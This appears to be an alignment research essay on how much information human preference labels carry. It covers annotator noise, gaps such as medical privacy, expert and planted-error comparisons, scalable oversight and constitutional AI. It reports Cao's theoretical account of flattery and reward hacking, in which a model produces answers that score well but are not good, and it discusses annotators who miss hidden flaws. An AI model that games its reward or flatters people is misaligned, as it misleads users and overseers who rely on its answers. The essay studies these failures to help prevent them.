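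Cao divides what a model learns from feedback into information about people's true targets and a remainder that includes the annotators' noise and biases. Once training has extracted all the information about the targets, further training can only fit the remainder. Cao says this is consistent with flattery and with reward hacking, in which a model produces answers that score well but aren't good. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this explanation.

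Labels also can't determine how to handle cases that are missing from the data. If no two answers in a dataset differ in how they treat medical privacy, the labels fit every possible weight on medical privacy equally well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 weights have this problem. At 7 bits each, 350 bits are missing, and extra labels about the other 950 weights can't supply them.

The reward model's score for an answer that reveals someone's medical records will depend on the pretrained model and the training procedure. The score may well be sensible, since the pretraining data probably included text about medical privacy, but the labels provide no check on it.

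### Getting the missing bits

The amount of missing information may be small. In the example with three unnoticed flaws, 3 bits are enough to choose among the eight remaining candidates, if someone can supply the right bits.

Better-informed annotators are one source of these bits. An annotator with expert knowledge, time to check facts, or a tool that flags doubtful claims may notice an invented statistic. If the random error rate stays the same, each label on a flawed pair from an annotator who notices the flaw supplies 1.6 bits for "good" over "looks good". About 62 of these labels would cancel the evidence from 6,200 ordinary ones.

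Xing applies the same reasoning to scalable oversight, the set of methods that help people judge AI work they can't easily check, such as having AI systems debate each other. These methods help to the extent that they increase annotators' attention to the comparisons that matter. But better-informed annotators still miss some flaws, so their labels can't separate "good" from "looks good to better-informed annotators". If an AI system helps them, they may also miss whatever it misses.

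Choosing which pairs to compare reduces the number of expert labels needed. If one pair in 100 has a hidden flaw, an expert would have to judge about 6,200 random pairs to find 62 flawed ones. A developer could instead create 62 pairs in which a polished answer contains a planted error. The developer already knows which answer is worse, so may not need an expert. Annotators who miss the error would make things worse, because each of their labels would supply 1.6 bits of evidence for "looks good". Developers can also write comparisons for missing cases such as medical privacy, but only for cases they think of.

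Written principles can settle some of these choices without any comparisons, even in cases missing from the data. An instruction to prefer an accurate answer over a more convincing false one directly distinguishes "good" from "looks good". *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites a finding that constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, made models more helpful and more harmless than standard human feedback did. The post suggests this method works well because preferences vary along only a few dimensions. Another possible reason is that principles supply information that ordinary comparisons lack.

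If the model's concept of accuracy is closer to "what people call accurate", an instruction to be accurate will select the wrong concept, and labels from people who share the mistake won't reveal it. In some areas, developers can test the model's understanding without relying on anyone's impression, for example by running its code or looking up its citations. They can't use such tests to determine how much privacy is worth giving up for a more helpful answer.
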